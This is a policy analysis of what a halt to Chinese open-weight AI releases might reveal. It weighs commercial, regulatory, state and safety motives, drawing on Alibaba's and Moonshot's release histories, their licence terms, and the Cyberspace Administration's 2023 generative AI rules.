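# What the United States could infer if Chinese AI labs stopped publishing their model weights

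## What does it mean to withhold weights, and what might it show?

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone may download and run. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. The leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly keep their models on servers they control and sell access to them. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on advanced AI, and in November the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba launched a new flagship model that nobody outside the company can download. Neither is a general halt, but a halt has become easy to imagine. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, wrote in July in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that a government limit on open releases "would be a revealing indicator of what officials are worried about". That holds if the limit comes from the government,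 but from outside, a lab that stops publishing because it wants to charge for its model looks much the same.

### Weights and API access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the program predicts text well. After that, anyone who has the weights has the model. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it the largest open model in the world in August 2026, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At one byte per weight, the model fits on a single consumer hard disk.

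Most people who use AI never hold any weights. They send text to the provider's server through an API and get an answer back. The provider can read each request, refuse it, raise the price, cut off a customer or a whole country, and retire the model. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on machines they choose, outside the provider's control, and train it further on their own data. They usually don't get the original training data or code, so they can modify the model but not rebuild it from scratch.

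Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes how American firms benefit from open weights, drawing on a November report from the House Select Committee on China and the Republicans of the House Homeland Security Committee. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into a proprietary coding model. According to the report, Airbnb said that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". The report also found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). However, it compared only API prices and did not work out what it costs a firm to run a model itself. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. If Chinese labs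 closed their models but kept selling cheap access, American firms might therefore keep some of the price advantage, but they would lose control over the model.

A lab can delete its own download page, but it can't recall weights it has already released, because copies will remain elsewhere. A halt would therefore withhold the next model and leave existing models in circulation, where they would fall behind newer ones within months. The leading open models reach a given score two to five months after the best closed ones, according to autumn figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

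### The Chinese share, and the companies behind it

Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on its site in the year to March 2026, the largest share of any country. Other estimates are higher, mostly because they count different things. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks only about 1,500 language models and counts downloads since November 2023. By March 2026, the Chinese models in that group had 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads, or 56%. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the Chinese share of open-weight use at 60.5% in research papers from 2026 that rely on a single model family.

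Downloads are a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand point out that an automated test that fetches the same file every night adds to the count each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of employees is counted once.

Six companies matter most here:

- Alibaba makes Qwen, the most downloaded open-weight family in the world.
- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, set off the current wave in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, and published its successor V4 in April 2026.
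- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and published K3 in the summer of 2026.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models and published GLM-5.3 in August 2026.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, sells access to its top models and does not publish them.

The state influences these companies through several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and public generative AI services. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports. In October, its Announcement 48 proposed extending these controls to 23 AI technologies. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, drafts the five-year plans and steers large industrial investment. In July, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that MOFCOM had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance,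 Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. Limiting foreign access is different from withholding weights, because a lab that doesn't publish its weights may still sell foreigners access to its models.

### Forms of withholding

Withholding weights means launching a model without publishing its weights, either temporarily or permanently. Labs have a range of options, including some that only come close to withholding, and what an outsider could learn varies considerably among them.

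The mildest way to withhold weights is to keep those of the flagship model private and publish smaller versions. Alibaba did this with Qwen4-Max, its November flagship, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported. Lambert and Brand find that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads they track, so a company can withhold its best model and keep most of its audience. Download counts would therefore barely change, and finding out whether Chinese labs are closing requires checking whether each lab still publishes the weights of its strongest model.

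A lab can also sell API access first and publish the weights weeks or months later. On launch day, outsiders cannot tell a delay from a permanent closure unless the company announces a release date and keeps to it. Open models are only two to five months behind closed ones, so even three months of exclusive sales covers much of the period in which a model stands out. A short delay is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond a commercial motive.

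A lab can also release a model with some abilities removed. It can filter the training data so that the model never learns skills such as attacking computer systems, or it can train the finished model to refuse such requests. The choice matters more for open models than for closed ones, because anyone who holds the weights can train refusals away with modest effort, whereas an ability the model never acquired is harder to add. Webster, commenting on the Reuters report in Transpacifica, noted that the "limits" under discussion could mean either removing abilities from models before release or withholding the most advanced models altogether. Labs may also remove abilities from models they don't publish. Alibaba filtered offensive cyber material out of the training data for Qwen4-Max, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, but kept the model closed.

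A restrictive licence leaves the weights available to everyone but forbids certain uses, such as commercial use. Lambert and Brand would still count such a model as open-weight, since their definition ignores the licence. Chinese labs used to impose such terms, but by 2025 their flagship models carried standard permissive licences with almost no conditions. *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, an article in The Decoder, covers an analysis in which Stanford researchers read this change as a deliberate move to speed up adoption abroad. A return to strict licences would be fairly easy to interpret. Licences bind companies with legal departments but do very little to stop criminals or foreign militaries, so a lab that was afraid of misuse would not rely on one.

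The last case is a halt by all the labs at once, which had not happened by the end of 2026. It would be the most informative, because competing companies rarely change policy together without a common cause. That cause could be the government, but it could also be a shared shortage of computing power or a shared need for revenue. Webster applied similar reasoning to a single company. When Alibaba kept a top model proprietary in the spring of 2026, some observers wondered whether the government was behind it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai then went on publishing, which suggested to Webster that Alibaba had made a business decision. His inference is reasonable but not certain, because a government could start with one company.

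### Securitization and danger

When people discuss why a state might close its models, they tend to confuse the state treating the models as a security matter with the models being dangerous.

The first is called securitization, a term from the study of international relations. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how someone with authority, typically a leader or an official, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as the state or the nation. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, it permits emergency measures that ordinary political rules would not allow. The book contrasts this with politicized issues, which governments handle through normal policy, and with issues that governments leave alone. It deliberately sets aside whether the threat is real and examines how a claim of threat wins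 acceptance and what it then permits.

A government securitizes AI when it treats the technology as a security threat, or as a security asset that others might get hold of, and considers exceptional control justified as a result. Much of what regulators do is not securitization. If the CAC requires a company to register a chatbot before offering it to the public, that is ordinary administration, even when it slows the release.

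Securitization also doesn't track danger, because a state can guard something harmless that it values. The Stanford researchers mention reports that DeepSeek executives faced travel restrictions at a time when anyone in the world could download DeepSeek's models. If the reports are right, somebody in China considered the company's people worth guarding, but that has no bearing on whether the models could hurt anyone. A lab can also publish a dangerous model because officials have not noticed the danger or have decided to accept it. Webster argues that Beijing can stop any release, and that since it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, officials did not regard them as an unacceptable risk. This seems right about what officials thought, but it doesn't establish that the models were safe. It may not even establish a settled policy, since Webster himself thinks Beijing has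 yet to decide how to balance openness against control.

### Four explanations

If a Chinese lab withholds a model, the commercial explanation is that it expects to earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away. Any cloud company can sell a published flagship, perhaps for less. The regulatory explanation is that a rule, or the expectation of one, makes publication unlawful, slow or risky. Such a rule might concern political content, data or trade, and have nothing to do with the armed forces. Under state direction, the Chinese state instructs or induces the lab to reserve the model for military or strategic purposes. This might well happen in secret, in which case outsiders would see only the effects. Finally, the developers may have safety concerns of their own. If they believe strangers could do serious harm with the weights, they might hold the model back, or trim it, without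 anyone in government having asked.

Several of these reasons can apply at once, and probably often do. A company that already wants to charge for its flagship model has little reason to resist a hint from a regulator, and a widely reported cyber incident gives it a respectable reason to withhold weights it already wanted to withhold for commercial reasons. Developers worried about misuse may persuade the regulator to act. Asking whether the lab would have published if a given factor had been absent is therefore more useful than looking for a single true motive.

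### Why the answer matters in Washington

If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, American policymakers would be inclined to conclude either that Beijing now treats the technology as a national security matter or that the models have become dangerous. State direction would fit the first conclusion, and developers' safety concerns would fit the second. Regulation could support either, depending on the rule. Policymakers could easily overlook a commercial explanation because it fits neither conclusion.

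Both readings would directly affect the debate over whether American companies should publish their own weights, which Chinese openness already influences. The Stanford researchers think DeepSeek's success probably made the United States more willing to accept the risks of open models to compete. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open models as a strategic asset, and a month later OpenAI published open weights for the first time in almost six years. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others jointly asked policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid restricting them.

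If the Chinese releases stopped, opponents of open weights could argue that even Beijing, which had much to gain from openness, had found it too dangerous. They could also argue that a rival's decision to withhold its models shows that models are worth protecting. Supporters could likewise assume that China had acted for security reasons, but conclude that the United States should publish more because it would no longer face Chinese competition in open models. Both sides might be misreading a decision that Alibaba or Moonshot made to increase cloud revenue.

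There is some reason to expect Americans to accept the alarming readings by default. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that American judgments about Chinese AI depend less on benchmarks than on perceived threat, and that fear of losing a race leads people to overreact to selective evidence. Official Washington already sees open release as strategic. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a working paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, describes it as part of a feedback loop that reinforces China's industrial dominance, and the House report calls it a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". That may be right, but if publishing and withholding would both count as evidence of a state strategy, the labs' behaviour can't help show whether there is one. A halt is evidence of state direction only to the extent that it would have been less likely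 if the labs were simply trying to make money, and that depends on how strong their commercial reasons for closing already are.

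## How far do commercial motives explain closed Chinese models?

By September 2026 Alibaba had launched five generations of its Max flagship and published the weights of only the latest. It released the four closed generations before July, when Reuters first reported that Beijing was discussing limits on foreign access. The obvious possible reason for keeping them closed is commercial.

### What it costs to give a model away

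A lab pays for training once, before it has sold anything, and then pays for computing power every time the model answers a request. Anyone who downloads published weights skips the cost of training. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on training, expects to sell 50 trillion tokens before the model is obsolete, and pays $2 in computing costs per million tokens. It must charge $4 per million to break even. A cloud company that downloaded the weights can charge $2.50 and make a profit. (These numbers are invented, but the gap exists whenever training is expensive and hosts compete on price.)

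According to BestHub, a site for developers, MiniMax restricted commercial use of its M2.7 model after Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance's cloud arm began selling cheap coding subscriptions built on open models. BestHub is a weak source, but the complaint that other companies profit from labs' open models is common. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that Chinese labs in general earn money only from their own APIs, which have limited reach, while other companies collect some of the revenue from their models.

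The labs can't easily absorb this. Z.ai (Zhipu), which trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025 and an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2026). The loss was more than four times its revenue. Its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 raised $552 million. Commentary on Stockopedia called the listing unusually early and noted that Sino-American tensions had hurt venture funding.

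American labs have had far more money to spend than Chinese labs. ChinaTalk's April 2026 article *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* estimates that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, against roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor who backed Alibaba early, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese labs. The Chinese state had spent hundreds of billions on chip hardware but had barely begun to support the labs. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese labs were closing their models because they needed the income.

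Closing a model only helps a lab commercially if it can sell access at a profit, and for a while that wasn't the case. Finterra (2026), an investor write-up that deserves some caution, puts Zhipu's 2024 gross margin at 0–5% on its public API and above 80% on systems installed on customers' own premises. At those margins, an exclusive API would have earned Zhipu almost no profit. But by June 2026, both Zhipu and MiniMax had raised their API prices, which Caixin Global attributes to strong demand and limited computing capacity. Higher prices make exclusivity worth more, so it isn't surprising that labs were more interested in closed models in 2026 than in 2024.

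### What openness buys

For a young company that few foreigners know, publishing weights is a form of advertising. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and according to Interconnected it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later generations. Few Americans had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were good and cheap. In July 2026 Kimi K3 made the front page of the New York Times.

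Alibaba has more to gain from open models because it also rents out computers. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Qwen's open models had attracted more than 290,000 developers, who built 113,000 variants of them. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who run a Qwen model locally also need cloud computing once their product is in real use. If he is right, server rentals can pay for a free model, provided those developers rent from Alibaba.

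Openness may also help with recruitment. In *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, Thorbecke cites a former GitHub employee who argues that open source is China's talent pipeline and part of the reason the country produces about half of the world's AI researchers. It's hard to say how much of that depends on publishing the weights of flagship models.

Chips probably matter more. Moonshot had so little computing capacity that it paused new sign-ups during the rush around K3. A lab that short of capacity can't serve everyone who wants its model, so a rival hosting the published model often takes customers the lab would have had to turn away. Publishing also reaches customers who would never send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in the state-run Global Times, argues that American chip restrictions pushed Chinese firms towards openness because they could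 not compete by running closed systems on massive computing power (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*).

Scarce chips therefore give a lab reasons both to keep a model exclusive and to let others host it. They raise API prices, which makes an exclusive model more valuable, but they also limit how much demand the lab can serve alone. Alibaba, which has a large cloud of its own, has more reason to keep a model exclusive, while Moonshot has more reason to let others host it. Both labs behaved roughly this way until the summer of 2026.

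### Who closed what before October 2026

Sources disagree on which Alibaba flagship was the first to stay closed. Jordamøn names Qwen3-Max, from September 2025. *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026), an article by the Italian IT firm noze, also begins its list of earlier Max models there. Both omit Qwen2.5-Max, which Alibaba offered through its API in January 2025 without publishing the weights. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an August 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, dates both the Max line and Alibaba's practice of keeping it closed to January 2025. The earlier date means Alibaba was already withholding its best model in the month DeepSeek released R1, 21 months before Announcement 48.

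| Date | Model | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Alibaba Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| September 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| February 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5 | Open |
| Around the start of April 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| By April 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5-Turbo | Closed |
| 16 and 22 April 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B | Open |
| 20 April 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
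| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Open |
| 20 May 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| July 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | Open, 11 days after launch |
| August 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | Open, 9 days after API launch |
| August 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Open |

In the spring of 2026, Alibaba attracted attention by launching three models within three days without releasing their weights: an upgraded image generator, Qwen3.5-Omni (which handles several media) and Qwen3.6-Plus (for multi-step tasks). It had already stopped releasing weights for its new video models. According to Jordamøn, the open WAN 2.1 and 2.2 had been downloaded over 30 million times, but Alibaba offered WAN 2.5 and its successors only as paid services. More than 100 developers backed a public request asking whether Alibaba would release the WAN 2.5 weights, but it had not done so by April.

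Alibaba has a straightforward financial motive to keep its flagship model closed. If customers can get the model only from Alibaba, it can help the company reach its target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40% a year. Alibaba has also pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years. In March it raised cloud storage prices by up to 34% and launched Wukong, a platform of AI agents for businesses, through which it planned to distribute Qwen3.6-Plus.

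Z.ai's behaviour was more mixed. It released GLM-5 as an open model in February, as Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM-5* reported, but then kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. In its 2025 results announcement, Knowledge Atlas expresses commercial value as the upper bound of a model's intelligence multiplied by the scale of token consumption. The company earns no revenue from tokens that other people generate on their own machines. Yet the same passage boasts of ranking first in the world among open models, so the company evidently wants the reputation as well as the paid usage.

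ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, two leading video generators, were also closed. ChinaTalk includes them in its account of the shift, but they are weak evidence for it. ByteDance has always kept its top models closed, so Seedance continued an existing policy. There is also no sign that China was holding back video models as a class, since MiniMax published a video generator, H3, in August.

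For years Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights, through its Llama models. In April 2026 it succeeded them with a new flagship, Muse Spark, whose weights it did not publish. No Chinese regulator was involved in that decision, but Meta may have had safety reasons as well as commercial ones, so the case can't isolate the profit motive. The Batch reports that a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 57 on a composite index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Qwen3.8-Max, whose Chinese developer published its weights, scored 58.

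### Alibaba's reversal

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July and promised to release the weights later. Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and said it would be open too. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* interpreted this partly as an attempt to disrupt Moonshot, which was using its exclusive period before the weights' release to turn interest into paying customers. Moonshot had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in June and was planning to go public. Alibaba offered its preview at a tenth of the normal price.

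On 3 August Alibaba opened the API to developers worldwide and scheduled the release of the weights for the following week (Alibaba, 2026). It published them on schedule, on 12 August, in what was the first open release of a Max-class model, according to the Qwen team's release log. But Alibaba held some features back. According to the Qwen model card, the open version reads only text and always reasons before it answers, while the paid version also accepts images and can skip the reasoning. By default, the paid version handles a million tokens of context and the open one about 262,000, which users can extend.

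In April, ChinaTalk wrote that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 "won’t change business reality facing the other labs". By mid-August, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai had all published new flagship models, which fit that account poorly. Thorbecke, also writing in April, expected a mixture of open and closed releases, which was closer to what happened.

K3 is the most plausible explanation for Alibaba's change. It scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points above Qwen3.8-Max. If a rival is about to publish a model as good as yours, customers can soon get something comparable from other cloud companies, and keeping your model exclusive earns you much less. Still, Alibaba kept its flagships closed throughout 2025 and early 2026 while other Chinese labs published strong models, so competition from open models can't be enough by itself to explain the change. Perhaps K3 mattered because it was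 so much better than earlier open models, or because it got so much publicity.

### Charging the hosts

A lab can also publish a model and still collect money from companies that sell access to it. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the model. However, a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. The threshold applies to all revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3, so it covers nearly every commercial host. Very large products must also display the name "Kimi K3". Companies that use the model internally don't have to pay.

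Nellis and Baptista reported for Reuters in *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*, citing an unnamed source, that Moonshot asks for up to 30% of the revenue. A share of that size largely removes the problem of hosts undercutting Moonshot. Let *c* be the cost of serving a million tokens. A host that keeps 70% of its price has to charge at least *c* / 0.7, or about 1.43*c*, to break even. At that price Moonshot receives 0.43*c* from the host, the same amount it would make by serving the customer itself at the same price and cost. On profit alone, Moonshot should then be indifferent about who runs the model, but because it is short of chips, it should prefer the host. A more efficient host could still charge less than Moonshot, but Moonshot would get its share of every sale.

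Prices were consistent with this on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and most charged the same as Moonshot, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed to Reuters that it had a commercial agreement with Moonshot. By late August Moonshot was seeking revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but the talks were at an early stage, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

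Earlier licences required much less. Willison notes that Kimi K2's licence, in July 2025, required only that very large products display the model's name. According to IntuitionLabs, the threshold was 100 million monthly users in Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B and 700 million in Meta's for Llama 4, so almost everyone was exempt.

Alibaba adopted similar terms within weeks. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports that companies that host the open Max model or build "AI work assistants" on it need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million in 12 months. Another model in the family has a licence that, as quoted by a user on the Qwen page for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, requires companies building work assistants to get a separate licence whatever their revenue. It defines a work assistant as a product mainly for coding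 or office work and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Alibaba is therefore charging companies that compete with its products. The fee probably didn't persuade Alibaba to publish, since it had promised open weights before Moonshot's licence came out and was still working out its own rate in early August.

The terms of these licences are good evidence of a commercial motive. K3's licence exempts internal use, so a foreign army could run the model on its own servers without owing Moonshot anything, while a cloud company that resells access to it has to negotiate. A company mainly worried about misuse or a rival state would not write a licence that way.

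Charging creates a new risk for Moonshot. Interconnected points out that American hosts used to download weights without dealing with the Chinese company. A contract gives the US government a transaction it could block.

### What the commercial explanation predicts

Alibaba closed its flagship models to make money and then opened one, presumably for the same reason. A commercial explanation that fits both choices risks fitting any choice, so it's useful only if it rules out some behaviour. There are at least four places to check whether it does.

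A company that wants revenue would probably keep publishing its smaller models, which attract developers and would earn relatively little as paid services. Alibaba said in April that it would keep releasing "developer-friendly sizes". In one week that month, it published a small Qwen3.6 model, launched the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, and published another small model. This pattern favours the commercial explanation only slightly, because a government worried about dangerous capabilities would also allow companies to publish weaker models.

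A lab that withholds its weights for commercial reasons should also keep selling to foreigners. Alibaba offered Qwen3.8-Max to developers worldwide, at 12 yuan (about $1.70) per million input tokens in China and $2 abroad. Foreign sales are the most useful of the four checks because a state that wanted to reserve a model for its own use would have little reason to let Americans rent it. But it might allow this if it only wanted to keep the weights out of foreign hands.

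If labs keep their flagships closed for commercial reasons, they should open them once newer models have replaced them and they have little left to earn. Baidu has done this with older generations of its ERNIE models, according to ChinaTalk. Alibaba still had not opened any earlier Max model when it published Qwen3.8-Max. But two days later it published Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a laptop in compressed form. The Batch gives that model 52 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for Qwen3.7-Max, the closed flagship of three months before. Publishing a higher-scoring model is hard to reconcile with the idea that Alibaba had closed Qwen3.7-Max because it was too capable to release.

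Finally, if the motives are commercial, licences should charge large hosts but not most other users. Moonshot's and Alibaba's licences both do this. Moonshot used the same terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched through its API on 23 October and whose weights it published later, according to the newspaper Metro Libre.

Three of the predictions hold and one holds only in part. This supports the commercial explanation less than it seems to, because such predictions are easier to find after the events. The explanation still fits the closures up to September 2026 fairly well, and a single closed flagship from Alibaba, such as Qwen4-Max in November, would be a return to its usual practice. But the new licences weaken the commercial case for closing. In early 2025 a lab that published its best model gave up most of the hosting revenue, whereas now it can ask for up to 30% of it. If Microsoft,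 Amazon and Google agree to pay and Chinese labs stop publishing anyway, lost hosting revenue will be a much less convincing explanation.

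## What hold does the Cyberspace Administration have over weight releases?

If lost hosting revenue could not explain a halt, the next explanation to consider would be intervention by a regulator, most obviously the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC already requires companies to file their chatbots and assess their security before offering them to the Chinese public. Those requirements concern the output a model gives people in China, and it is much less clear that they extend to published weights.

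### The 2023 rules

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other central government departments issued in July and which took effect in August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for the output as if they had produced it themselves. The output must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not, among other things, incite subversion or separatism. Providers that discover illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

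Article 17 also requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, treats these two duties as the core regulatory requirements. Officials can also make a provider explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. Most penalties come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

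Companies, universities and others may develop and use generative AI without meeting any of these duties, as long as they don't offer it to the mainland public. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), also from Han Kun, notes that this greatly reduces the compliance burden during research and lets firms use AI internally with less worry. A service that a Chinese lab sells only to foreigners also falls outside the rules.

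According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft measures of April 2023 covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the Chinese public, directly or indirectly. The final text drops the word "develops" and covers only those who serve the public directly.

### Is a download a service?

The Interim Measures never mention downloadable weights, so the answer depends on two definitions in Article 22. "Generative AI technology" means models and related technologies. A provider is someone who uses that technology to provide a service, including through "programmable interfaces and other means". On the natural reading, weights are technology, and posting them is not a service, because the person who downloads the file gets no text or images until somebody runs the model. The changes to the draft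 also support this reading, since publishing weights serves the public only very indirectly. A regulator could argue that "other means" covers posting weights, but posting them probably triggers neither the assessment nor the filing.

| What happens | Do the 2023 rules apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A lab trains a model and uses it internally | No |
| A lab sells API access only to foreigners | No |
| A lab offers a chatbot or an API to the mainland public | Yes |
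| A lab posts weights on a download site | Probably not |
| Another company runs those weights as a public service in China | Yes, and the duties fall on that company |

A lab that withholds its flagship model's weights and sells access in China takes on more duties than one that only publishes them, so the rules as written give labs no reason to withhold weights. In practice the difference is small, because most labs that publish weights also run their own services.

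The CAC's leverage comes from those services. It could delay a lab's filing, or keep the lab under inspection, until the lab dropped a planned release. It could also pressure whoever distributes the file. A rough precedent came in July 2023, two weeks before the rules took effect, when a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services in China. According to 解 and 赵, the store told developers that the government had been tightening its supervision and that their apps lacked the necessary licences. Webster argued that Beijing can stop any release by "legal or other means". The legal means cover little, so Beijing would probably rely mostly on the others, and outsiders would see very little of this.

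The CAC has a reason to care about weights. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* explains that, in practice, the content rules oblige developers to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and to filter the model's output. Someone who downloads the weights gets whatever political restraint the training put into the model, but not any filter that runs on the provider's server.

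### From guidance to release rules

Chinese regulators often try out an idea in non-binding guidance before they turn it into standards or law. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published the first version of one such document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024 (TC260, 2024). A year later, it issued a second version jointly with the national computer emergency response centre.

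*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, which implies that version 1.0 contained little about them. Version 2.0 warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" from it. In response, it proposes only a more thorough assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It doesn't suggest that labs stop publishing. For knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, it recommends leaving sensitive material out of the training data, which works equally well for open and closed models.

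None of this is binding, but it could become so fairly quickly. TC260 drafted a plan of technical standards four months after version 1.0, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Version 2.0 also proposed grading AI by its level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Ten days later the committee invited organizations to help draft a grading standard. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) summarizes a draft for comment, dated 15 July 2026, that seems to be the result. The draft grades applications, so by itself it would not determine what happens to weights. The existing national standard, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, likewise addresses services. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter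 parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so often.

A standard on publishing models would be new. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the standards body has begun drafting rules for how open models are released and reused, and that the NDRC has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems. If the standard requires labs to test or register a model before posting it, it will close the gap that the 2023 rules left, which could delay releases without ending them.

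Chinese legal scholars have proposed stronger controls. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable, which Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe in some detail. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers there:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file it with a regulator.
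- Frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and would come under export controls.
- Developers would in principle not open core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, for instance because they would help someone make biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the tiered approach to a general audience. Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on this approach, though they note that it has not reached legislation. A roundtable, some journal articles and a commentary account seem like thin evidence for that conclusion. The proposals do show that the options under discussion in China include a partial closure, which would remove the strongest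 models from download sites and leave the rest.

However, some evidence suggests that the CAC is not preparing to shut down open releases. In April 2026 the download site ModelScope published *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem*, a report in favour of open-source AI. The report was part of a programme of the World Internet Conference, an annual event that the CAC has backed from the start. It would be odd for the agency to support such a report if it were planning a shutdown, though conference papers rarely commit anyone to a policy.

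### Would the CAC act against dissidents?

Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to clamp down on open models out of fear of what dissidents could do with them, though people who expect a clampdown often assume that this fear will come sooner or later. To reach many people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, so the authorities could probably trace any large effort, whether or not AI wrote the messages. He adds that some political discipline is built into the models' weights, and that the best models need very expensive hardware.

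The last two points are weaker than the first. Users can train away political refusals like any others, and a dissident doesn't need Kimi K3 to write pamphlets, since a laptop model such as Qwen3.8-27B is surely good enough. But these objections support Webster's conclusion more than they weaken it. If small models suffice and copies of them are already everywhere, withholding the next flagship would do almost nothing to hinder dissidents. Officials who feared dissident use would have to restrict small models too, and they would be starting years too late.

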